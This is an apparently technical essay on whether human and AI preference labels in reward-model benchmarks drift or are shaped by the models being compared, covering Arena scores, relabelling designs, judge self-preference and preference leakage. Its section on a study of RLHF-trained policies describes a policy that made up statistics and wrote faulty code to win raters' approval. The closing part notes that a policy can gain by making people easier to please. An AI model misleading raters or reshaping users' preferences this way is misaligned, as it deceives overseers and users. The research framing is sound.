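Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula, so only the differences between them matter. To compare scores from different dates, LMArena fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. This makes the graphs readable, but they can show changes that did not happen. If voters came to like Mixtral less while their opinions of all other models stayed the same, Mixtral would remain at 1114 and every other score would rise. Tracking the difference between two other unchanged models is safer.

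Style coefficients measure preferences more directly. As LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, explains, its scores come from a logistic regression that estimates the strength of each model from wins and losses. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers, such as their length or formatting. With one style feature, the regression is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left wins})}{P(\text{right wins})} = \beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}})$$

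where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $s$ measures the style of its answer, and $\gamma$ is the style coefficient. If $\gamma$ is 0.3 for length, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins 57% of the time. If voters stopped caring about length, $\gamma$ would fall to 0 and the answer would win 50%.

LMArena describes the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time, which is some evidence against a broad change in how much people like longer or more heavily formatted answers. But the coefficients are averages over all prompts, so opposite changes on different kinds of prompt could again cancel out. The coefficients also do not cover qualities such as tact or humour.

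The model scores are harder to interpret because the site changed. From 27 May 2025, a new interface let users continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models. If the user had picked a winner, both new models received the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes were still the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model. Someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that voters had lost interest in Gemini's style.

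The mix of prompts also changed, with more coding and hard prompts and less creative writing, but some of that change was an artefact. The share of prompts in the instruction-following category fell sharply, largely because LMArena had replaced the language model that sorted them. In LMArena's tests, the old classifier found 88.6% of the prompts that belonged in the category (its recall), but only 56.6% of the prompts it put there belonged (its precision). The new one had a recall of 69.8% and a precision of 88.6%. The reported share is the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so the new classifier would put about half as many prompts in the category as the old one, even if users had sent the same prompts.

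### When a reward model fails on newer labels

A drop in accuracy on newer labels can be just as misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot, describes reward models trained on successive batches of human preferences. The model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 scored 72.5% on the September batch, but 56% to 58% on the three batches from October to December.

The apparent complete change in people's preferences within weeks more likely came from unfamiliar prompts and answers in the new batches than from raters reversing their opinion of similar answers. A later reward model, trained on all the batches, scored 74.2% on both the September and the December labels. Such a reversal would have made it hard to fit both sets with one reward model. The test cannot rule out some real reversals, because the later model might have distinguished newer chatbots' answers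 from older ones and learned a different preference for them.

Testing whether a label is out of date requires having raters judge the same prompt and answers again. *CharacterFlywheel* credits its consistent labels partly to annotation guidelines that hardly changed. New instructions could reverse many labels even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

### How often people contradict themselves

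Some labels will change on a second vote even if preferences have not. The most detailed measurements of this come from studies that repeatedly asked people the same moral question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) described pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked participants which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past crimes.

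Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that participants would not recognize the pairs. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

Keswani and colleagues measured how often participants departed from their own most frequent choice when they saw the same pair of patients repeatedly. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and it was more common when each patient had several advantages over the other.

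A second vote would reverse a larger share of labels than these figures. If someone departs from their usual choice with probability $q$ each time, two of their votes differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, since either vote may be the unusual one. This gives about 11% for $q$ = 6% and 32% for $q$ = 20%. Both results are approximate because people differ in how consistent they are.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier run a smaller version, with up to ten sessions over two weeks, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In the larger of its two studies, 52 participants departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time on pairs with an obvious answer and 12% to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Votes on one controversial pair split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet participants made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time. That figure would have been about 59% if they had tossed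 a coin for each of 20 votes. Most of the even split therefore came from disagreement between participants rather than indecision.

The only comparable figures here for AI answers come from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first rated it "much better", and 58.6% where they had rated it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true rate of change could be from about 20% to 45%. But if about a third of labels change when people are asked again after three days, finding that a third had changed after two years would not be evidence that preferences had changed.

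### Separating change from noise

Random inconsistency should be about as common after two days as after ten, whereas real changes accumulate. To tell them apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

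They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 participants who were least consistent on both measures, errors increased with the number of later questions in three of four tests, so a model of these participants' preferences was going out of date within two weeks.

Fitting a model to a person's choices also adds noise. Boerstler and colleagues measured this noise by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer and using the other facts only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants. More than half of the apparent disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore have appeared even if that person had followed the same rule throughout.

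A lasting change can still have a poor reason behind it. Over the sessions, many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what they really valued, or may just have been tired. Researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone, so in a relabelling study they should also ask some raters why they changed their minds.

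### Relabelling a sample

To check a benchmark, its makers can have raters label a sample again after a few days and once more after several months:

1. Draw items at random from each category. Leave out items that a program can check.
2. Collect a first set of labels, with the answers in random order.
3. After a few days, show the same raters the same items in a new order, without their earlier choices. The share of labels that change is the short-interval flip rate, $s$.
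4. After several months, repeat this with the same instructions. The share that differs from the first set is the long-interval flip rate, $l$.
5. Include some pairs with an obvious answer in every round. If many of those flip, the raters are not paying attention.

If the raters are equally inconsistent in every round, the share $c$ of preferences that have really reversed follows from the two rates:

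$$l = s(1-c) + (1-s)c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{l-s}{1-2s}$$

If the short-interval rate is 10% and the long-interval rate is 15%, $c$ is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%. This is more than the 5-point difference because a rater's random slip sometimes cancels out a real reversal.

The makers of an older benchmark can no longer measure $s$ with the original raters, but they can collect two new sets of labels a few days apart. They can then compare the disagreement between the old and new labels with the disagreement between the two new sets. If the old and new labels disagree more, that is evidence of change only if the new raters resemble the original ones and follow the same instructions.

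Asking the same raters again shows whether individuals have changed their opinions, while asking newly recruited raters shows whether opinion in the population has changed. The Arena study found both kinds of change. Neither comparison shows why opinions changed, and one possible reason is contact with one of the models being compared.

### How many items it takes

A sample of a few hundred items may be too small. The following figures assume true flip rates of 10% and 15%, measured on separate samples of the same size, and the usual 5% significance test.

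| Items per round | 95% interval if the measured difference is 5 points | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.1 to 14.1 | 19% |
| 400 | 0.4 to 9.6 | 57% |
| 700 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 81% |
| 1,600 | 2.7 to 7.3 | 99% |

With 400 items per round, the study would miss the change more than four times in ten. Even when it detected a change, the share of outdated labels could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 12%. If the 400 items were split evenly across five categories, researchers could learn almost nothing about any one category from its 80 items.

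Using the same items in both rounds helps because close calls tend to flip in both, so much of that noise cancels. If 5% of the items flipped in both rounds, the interval for 400 items would narrow to between 1.2 and 8.8 points.

Real changes in preference are far harder to detect when raters are inconsistent. If 32% of labels flip after a few days, as in the retest on AI answers, a real reversal of 6% of preferences raises the flip rate over the long interval by only about 2 percentage points. Detecting that increase with 80% probability would take nearly 7,000 items per round.

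Using several raters per item can solve much of this. A short-interval flip rate of 32% means that each vote departs from the rater's settled preference 20% of the time. If five raters share a preference and make errors independently, their majority is wrong only 6% of the time, and the majority label's flip rate is 11%. The study then needs about 760 items, or 3,800 votes per round, which is little more than half as many votes as with one rater per item. The reduction is smaller if raters disagree because their tastes differ.

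*CharacterFlywheel* shows that testing reward models against single votes can hide differences in their accuracy. In one of its experiments, three raters judged each pair. Measured against the vote of one randomly chosen rater, the trained reward models were barely more accurate than an untrained one, at 59% to 60% compared with 59%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the trained models reached about 71%, compared with 67% for the untrained one. But a relabelling study should not keep only unanimous items, because opinion is probably most likely to shift on the close ones.

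### Looking for a direction

If preferences have not changed, a rater is as likely to switch from the longer answer to the shorter one as the other way, even if most raters preferred longer answers in both rounds. An imbalance between the two kinds of switch can therefore reveal a change in preferences that the total number of switches does not.

Suppose 60 of 400 labels flip over several months. If 40 of those flips go from the longer answer to the shorter one and 20 go the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. That is stronger evidence than the difference between a 10% and a 15% flip rate in samples of the same size. Researchers have to decide in advance which features to test, because checking twenty will probably turn up a pattern in one of them by luck.

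A developer who only wants to know whether reward model A still beats reward model B can relabel just the pairs on which the two models disagree. When both models prefer the same answer, a reversed label changes both scores equally, so the gap stays the same. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the models disagree on only 140. Relabelling all 140 would have shown that B was now ahead, with about a seventh of the work of relabelling everything. However, the flip rate on these pairs is a poor guide to the rate across the whole benchmark, because reward models tend to disagree on close calls.

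## Checking whether the labels were shaped by the models being compared

Relabelling a benchmark can show that people's preferences have changed, but not why. If one of the models being compared caused the change, the comparison may favour that model. The model may have written the answers, supplied the verdicts, misled the raters or accustomed people to its style.

Researchers can check whether a model being compared shaped the labels by changing the judge or the writer, keeping most of the evaluation the same, and seeing whether the ranking changes. They can't check this directly, because they would have to repeat the labelling in a world without that model.

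### The models that wrote the answers

Raters can only choose among the answers a benchmark includes. If every condolence letter in it came from models that write five warm paragraphs, no rater can record a preference for three plain lines, and a reward model that would have scored the short letter highest gets no credit for it.

Which language models write the answers can also favour particular reward models. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, then had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank the eight answers to each prompt. The reward models built on each base ranked answers from that base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than the other reward models did. Differences in the quality of the answers do not explain this, because all the reward models ranked the same answers.

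This lean was statistically significant, and it remained in comparisons between reward models with the same training data. Reward models trained on the Tulu project's preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more, probably because some answers in that data came from Tulu.

A reward model seems to inherit some of its preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or on Google's open Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every possible one-word answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom"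 highest.

Across all ten, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, and the Llama-based models ranked words about ability and success higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, before any training on preferences. These rankings cover single words rather than full answers, so they do not show how much a benchmark score would change.

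Reward models tend to favor answers written by their own base model, which is why RewardBench 2 draws its answers from many models. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 80% of the time when unrelated models wrote both, 85% when its base model wrote the better one, and 74% when its base model wrote the worse one. If one model wrote all the correct answers, reward models built on it would gain five points, but if the same pool of models supplied both the correct and the wrong answers, the gains and losses would nearly cancel.

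The pool of models that wrote the answers is still uneven. Four of the eight models used for the Focus subset descend from Llama 3.1. No Gemma model appears in any of the published pools, so a Gemma-based reward model is never tested on answers from its own base model.

A direct test is to have a different model write the items. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark for LLM judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a single planted flaw. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the published items, and Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote a second set from the same instructions and source documents.

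With the second set, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th place among 21 judges, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98). The exact places are uncertain because the second set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first. Still, both models moved in the direction we would expect from a writer's advantage.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. However, the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own style would not favour either one. More likely, a model easily detects the kinds of flaws it would insert. A reward model built on that same model might share this advantage, and using several models to write the conversations would reduce it.

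### LLM judges and their own relatives

An LLM judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so counting how often judges pick their own answers mixes bias with quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Who Judges Matters* by having judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own answers. The judges saw each pair in both orders and gave 9,312 verdicts on answers to 194 prompts.

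The table gives each family's average score, counting a win as 100%, a loss as 0% and a tie as 50%. The middle column can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Family | Score from its own family's judge | That judge's average score for the other three families | Average score from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
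| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first and last columns measures bias better than comparing the first two, because it holds the answers fixed and changes only the judge. By that measure, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from a judge of their own family, and the gains ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The first two columns make Qwen's judge look strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi's judge look neutral, but those gaps also reflect the quality of the answers. The other judges' scores confirm that Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

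Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers without knowing who wrote them. Accounting for these human verdicts did not reduce the estimated family effect. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, because 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the two answers changed places, and each flip counted as a tie.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Answers from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, per token, as answers from other families. The family effect shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, though they do not treat that as proof that familiarity is the cause.

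If familiarity drives the preference, hiding the writer's name should not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did.

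Two other studies suggest that the effect extends to judges that assess images with text and to newer models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the image-and-text judges it tested, though GPT-4o's was relatively low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. It reports that they were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model answered.

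*PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of AI agents, compares three evaluators' accuracy on items they had generated themselves with their accuracy on other items. One did 9.1 percentage points better on its own items, one did 0.6 points worse, and one did 15.7 points worse. The gaps mostly matched how difficult the items were for all evaluators. This is evidence against a large, universal bias, but differences in difficulty that large could easily hide a bias of a few points.

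The simplest safeguard is to exclude judges that are related to the model they grade. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the model under test. For reward models, comparing vendors is not enough, because a reward model built on Qwen may have learned its preferences from GPT-4o's judgments, which would make GPT-4o a related judge too.

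### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this indirect relationship. Preference leakage occurs when an LLM judge overrates a model because that model was trained on data produced by the judge or by a related model.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small language model on each set of answers, and called these copies students. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two standard sets of questions.

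The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the rival teacher. Suppose the two rates average 50%. A score of 23.6% then means that the student wins 61.8% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38.2% when the rival teacher does. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

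| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task, however, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

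The students of GPT-4o and Llama are an exception, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models tested. These scores may mean that neither judge was biased, but a check that uses only two judges can miss a bias they share. If GPT-4o and Llama favored the same style, both would overrate both students equally and the score would still be about zero.

Reward models usually learn from verdicts rather than by imitating answers, so their leakage may be smaller. When Li and colleagues used DPO to train the students on the judges' verdicts, the leakage score was 5.2%. Leakage of that size could still change the order of reward models separated by a point or two.

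GPT-4o helped to label the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, where people only spot-checked the items, and the Tulu preference data consists of GPT-4o's verdicts. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on either Tulu's data or Skywork's, starting from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the best results for each base model, the Tulu-trained reward models scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality than the Skywork-trained ones. On Safety, where GPT-4o also helped with the labeling but people checked every item, the Skywork-trained models scored 5.2 to 9.1 points higher.

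Leakage could produce this pattern, but it could equally arise if models learned more about facts from Tulu's data and more about refusals from Skywork's. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could have people relabel a random sample of Factuality items using reference works. If the Tulu-trained models lost much of their lead on the new labels, leakage would be the more likely explanation.

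When new human labels for the whole benchmark are too expensive, a small set can help correct the judge. Li and colleagues used pairs that people had already labelled, with one answer in each written by a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but with a prompt meant to counter the bias, the gap was 18.3 points.

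### Answers that convince without being right

Human raters have no base model, but a policy trained on human approval may learn to persuade them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. The two tasks were answering questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. The story task used two reward models, one built for that task and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward depended on passing only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests when they checked code.

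They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, allowing up to three minutes per answer and ten per program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, using only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

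| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, while correctness hardly improved. The trained policy generated made-up statistics to support wrong answers, and its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent no less time on the trained policy's outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

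Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models were not given the stories. The policy was given only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not identify correct answers, so they could reward little besides persuasive writing.

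Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. They had also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. When they made those two changes but kept the truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

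Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the training on programs, although they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original figures therefore remain good evidence that people under time pressure can accept most of a policy's wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that a sound training process produces such a policy. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, especially for future models.

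Researchers can look for this effect in a benchmark by adding questions with known answers to the set that raters label, then comparing how often raters accept wrong answers from each model. Every model should answer the same questions, because a model whose mistakes fall on harder questions would otherwise look more persuasive than it is. Researchers can also have raters with more time relabel a sample of the answers. If these raters reverse many verdicts that favoured one model, the original labels probably overrated that model's answers.

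Collecting more labels from the same kind of rater does not solve the problem because, as Casper and colleagues warn, failures in training and testing are then correlated. Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs and choose a persuasive wrong answer in 100 of them. Reward models P and Q each rank 810 of the other 900 pairs correctly. P has learned the raters' mistake and repeats it on 80 of the 100 pairs, while Q repeats it on 20.

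| | Matches the raters' labels | Ranks the truly better answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model P | 89% | 83% |
| Reward model Q | 83% | 89% |

The benchmark ranks the worse reward model first. A second panel with the same weakness would produce the same ranking, and a policy trained against P could get high ratings from that panel too.

### Whether people come to prefer what they use

People may also come to like the style of the chatbot they use most. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the studies described here measured the same people's preferences before and after they used a particular model. Arena voters became harder to please as they gained experience, but that is a change in their general standard rather than a move towards one model's style.

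The closest Arena finding comes from continued conversations, where Gemini models' performance dropped less when the winning answer passed on to them came from another Gemini model. LMArena found this for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a stronger effect for Flash. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

Voters might have got used to Gemini's style after one answer. LMArena's interpretation is that Gemini models perform better when they continue from other Gemini models' text. A simpler possible explanation is that everyone who continued from a winning Gemini answer had just voted for it, so this group probably contained more people who already liked that style. The data cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could if researchers chose the earlier answer at random and sometimes showed it only to the voter or only to the new models.

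To test longer-term habit, researchers could randomly assign people to use model X or model Y for several weeks. Before and after, everyone would compare the same pairs of answers, one from each model, without seeing the models' names. Suppose the share of votes for X's answers rises from 50% to 54% among people who used X and falls from 50% to 49% among those who used Y. The effect of exposure is then 5 points. If all votes were independent, detecting an effect this large with 80% probability would take about 3,100 votes from each group in each round.

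Comparing existing users of X with existing users of Y would be much cheaper, but it would not show whether X shaped its users' preferences, because they may have chosen X for a style they already liked.

### Comparing the gaps between two reward models

People evaluating reward models often have no access to the labelling process, so they cannot run such experiments. They can still test for a link between a reward model and the people or judges who labelled the benchmark if they have a second set of labels.

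Suppose reward model A is built on a model from family X, and reward model B is not. Judges from family X label 1,000 pairs of answers, and judges with no known connection to X label the same pairs.

| | Labels from X's judges | Labels from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 84% | 78% |
| Reward model B | 79% | 80% |
| A's lead over B | +5 points | −2 points |

A's 6-point drop alone would not be enough evidence, because the second set of labels might just contain more random errors. But random errors should only shrink A's lead, not reverse it. The 7-point difference between the two leads measures how much more A benefits from X's judges than B does.

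Pairs on which both sets of judges agree add the same amount to both columns, so only the disagreements matter. If the judges disagree on 160 pairs, these scores mean that A sides with X's judges on 110 of them and B does so on 75. Suppose A and B side with different judges on 65 of the 160 pairs, and A sides with X's judges on 50 of those and B on 15. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. The 95% interval for the 7-point difference runs from about 4 to 10 points.

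Judges from family X may recognize good answers that the others miss, so this result does not show which judges are right. To find out, the researcher can have independent experts examine the 65 pairs without knowing how anyone voted. At 20 minutes per pair, this takes about 22 hours. If the experts mostly prefer B, the labels from X's judges make A look better than it is.

The other judges should come from several model families, since a single family might share X's preferences or have a link to B. Each judge should compare every pair in both orders. The researcher also needs to trace which models wrote A's and B's training answers and which models labelled them, because a reward model can have links to X even if it is built on a different model.

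The same calculation works with human raters, grouped by whether they regularly use X. A difference between the groups would show that A's lead depends on who is asked, but only random assignment can show whether using X changed the raters' preferences.

### When influence improves a judgement

Some labels shaped by a model are better than the labels they replaced. A person who has used a good chatbot for a year may have learned that a useful answer about chest pain includes advice on when to call an ambulance, and may now reject an answer without it that they would have accepted a year ago. The model changed the label, but people also learn what a good answer looks like from teachers, books and colleagues, and we don't usually regard that as corrupting their judgment.

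Researchers can check whether raters have learned something or have only become familiar with a model's style. If people have learned to value the advice, they should prefer it whichever model gives it, and the preference should last when they have more time and better information. If they favour the advice only when it is phrased X's way, familiarity is a better explanation. Where answers can be checked, raters who have learned something should also pick the correct one more often than before. The raters in the story experiment fail this test because they became worse at spotting wrong answers.

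Even labels that reflect real learning can make a comparison unfair. If people learned to expect the ambulance advice from using X, a reward model built on X may match their labels because of its base model rather than its training method. A developer who wants to satisfy today's users can accept those labels, since they record what those users now want. But a researcher comparing training methods should build both reward models on the same base model. Otherwise, one method may score higher because its reward model was built on X.

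## Running a simulation in which the gold reward changes

Measuring how a chatbot changes its users' tastes would take weeks of use and thousands of votes. In a simulation, researchers can make the gold reward change by any rule and see the consequences much sooner. But the rule is an assumption, so the results show only what would happen if people changed that way.

Researchers can first let the gold model change over time regardless of what the policy does, and then let it depend on which policies the simulated people have used.

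### A gold reward that changes with time

A time-varying gold model takes the date as an extra input, so the same answer can win most comparisons in one round and lose most in a later one. Researchers must specify when the change starts, how fast it happens, where it ends and which features of an answer it affects. For example, if simulated people grow tired of formal letters, their scores for correct arithmetic should stay the same.

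Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built several simulations of this kind to test training methods for language models. They dated the training labels from step 1 to step 100 and treated step 101 as the present. The preferences changed in three ways:

| Old preferences | New preferences | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model PairRM | Reward model ArmoRM | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 |
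| ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | Sudden or gradual |
| Survey opinions from the United States | Survey opinions from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual, over the middle third |

For the switch from PairRM to ArmoRM, they also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagree, from 50% to 100%.

The printed formula for the gradual change from helpfulness to safety has its two weights swapped, so anyone reproducing the change should check the code. As written, the formula would make the reward jump to safety at step 33, return gradually to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66.

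Son and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, which weights all labels equally, with a version that gives older labels less weight. In two of the three set-ups, a label lost 5% of its weight with each step of age. If preferences change at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, but this discounting gives those labels 65% of the total weight.

A policy trained by DPO implies a score for every answer, based on how much more likely training has made that answer. Accuracy was the share of held-out pairs on which these scores agreed with the labels for step 101. Discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most pairs. On the survey opinions, discounting reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, discounting and ordinary DPO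 did about equally well.

These results show that old labels can mislead a learner, but the simulated changes were very large. If 6% of the preferences in a real benchmark had reversed, the change would be far below the range where discounting made a difference. The switch from PairRM to ArmoRM also reflects differences in how two teams built their reward models, not a change in what people wanted. The score is itself a static benchmark, dated to the last step, so it cannot show overoptimization.

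*PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for adapting to users whose preferences change, reports the average reward in each epoch (one round of training) instead. In one test, the rewards of 75% of users gradually reversed over three epochs and then stayed fixed for seven. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the change. By the tenth epoch, PEARL's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a method that always chose the option that looked best so far, because PEARL had kept trying other options while preferences were changing.

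Part of the early fall may come from how the simulation changes the reward rather than from the policies' choices. The simulation blends each reward with its opposite in changing proportions, so halfway through the change a user gives every option the same reward. A user whose taste in letters changed from formal to relaxed would not normally become completely indifferent along the way. *PEARL* also assumes that preferences settle after a transition, but the voters on Chatbot Arena kept getting stricter for more than a year.

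### What a time-varying gold reward can measure

When the gold reward changes, researchers can measure how far a reward model falls behind it, how quickly the model catches up, and whether keeping all the old labels still helps, as it did for Wolf and colleagues under a fixed gold model.

A single accuracy figure can hide what a reward model loses by adapting. Suppose preferences reverse on 10% of pairs. A reward model that keeps to the old preferences scores 90% on the unchanged pairs and 10% on the changed ones, for an overall accuracy of 82%. Another that has adapted scores 85% and 60%, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes the goal as satisfying current preferences while preserving behaviour that people approved earlier. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on changed and unchanged pairs separately.

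Updating a reward model during training does not make it follow changing preferences. For example, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations. The training pairs consist of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, so no new labels are needed. The method raised win rates on a standard chat test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, but it gives the reward model no information about changes in people's preferences during training.

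### A gold reward that depends on the policy

To simulate influence, researchers also have to specify which answers each simulated person sees, how strongly those answers change the person's preferences, and whether the effect fades. They must decide whether seeing a style every day makes people like it more or less, since either might happen.

In this made-up example, people's reward for a policy is its accuracy plus $w$ times its agreeableness. Policy P scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for agreeableness, while policy Q scores 0.75 and 0.3.

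| Weight on agreeableness | Reward for P | Reward for Q |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.2$ | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| $w = 0.8$ | 1.32 | 0.99 |

People start with a weight of 0.2 and prefer Q. If using P raises their weight to 0.8, they come to prefer P, although neither policy has changed. They prefer P once $w$ exceeds 0.25, so a small increase would be enough. If using Q leaves the weight at 0.2, a developer who launched either policy would later find that users preferred it to the other.

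Rewards computed with different weights share no common scale, so the rise in P's reward from 0.78 to 1.32 does not show that its users are better off. The same preferences could be written as agreeableness + accuracy/$w$. Q would still win at first and P later, but P's reward would fall from 3.90 to 1.65.

Researchers can safely compare P with Q under one set of weights at a time. They can also convert the scores into vote percentages, which are comparable before and after the change. If the rewards in the table are Bradley-Terry scores, P wins 49% of votes against Q at the start and 58% after the change. These percentages do not show whether the earlier or the later voters should decide.

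### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. They added a variable $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action can change it:

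$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A fixed gold model is the special case with only one possible $\theta$. If $\theta$ changes but the action does not affect it, the gold reward varies only with time.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how $\theta$ changes under a policy with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. "Doing nothing" can be hard to define for a real product, but in a simulation researchers can rerun the same period with the same people but without the policy. Without this control run, they would mistake changes that would have happened anyway for the policy's influence.

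The model does not say which $\theta$ should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a cost in each:

| Rule | Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people have at each moment | A policy can gain by making people easier to please |
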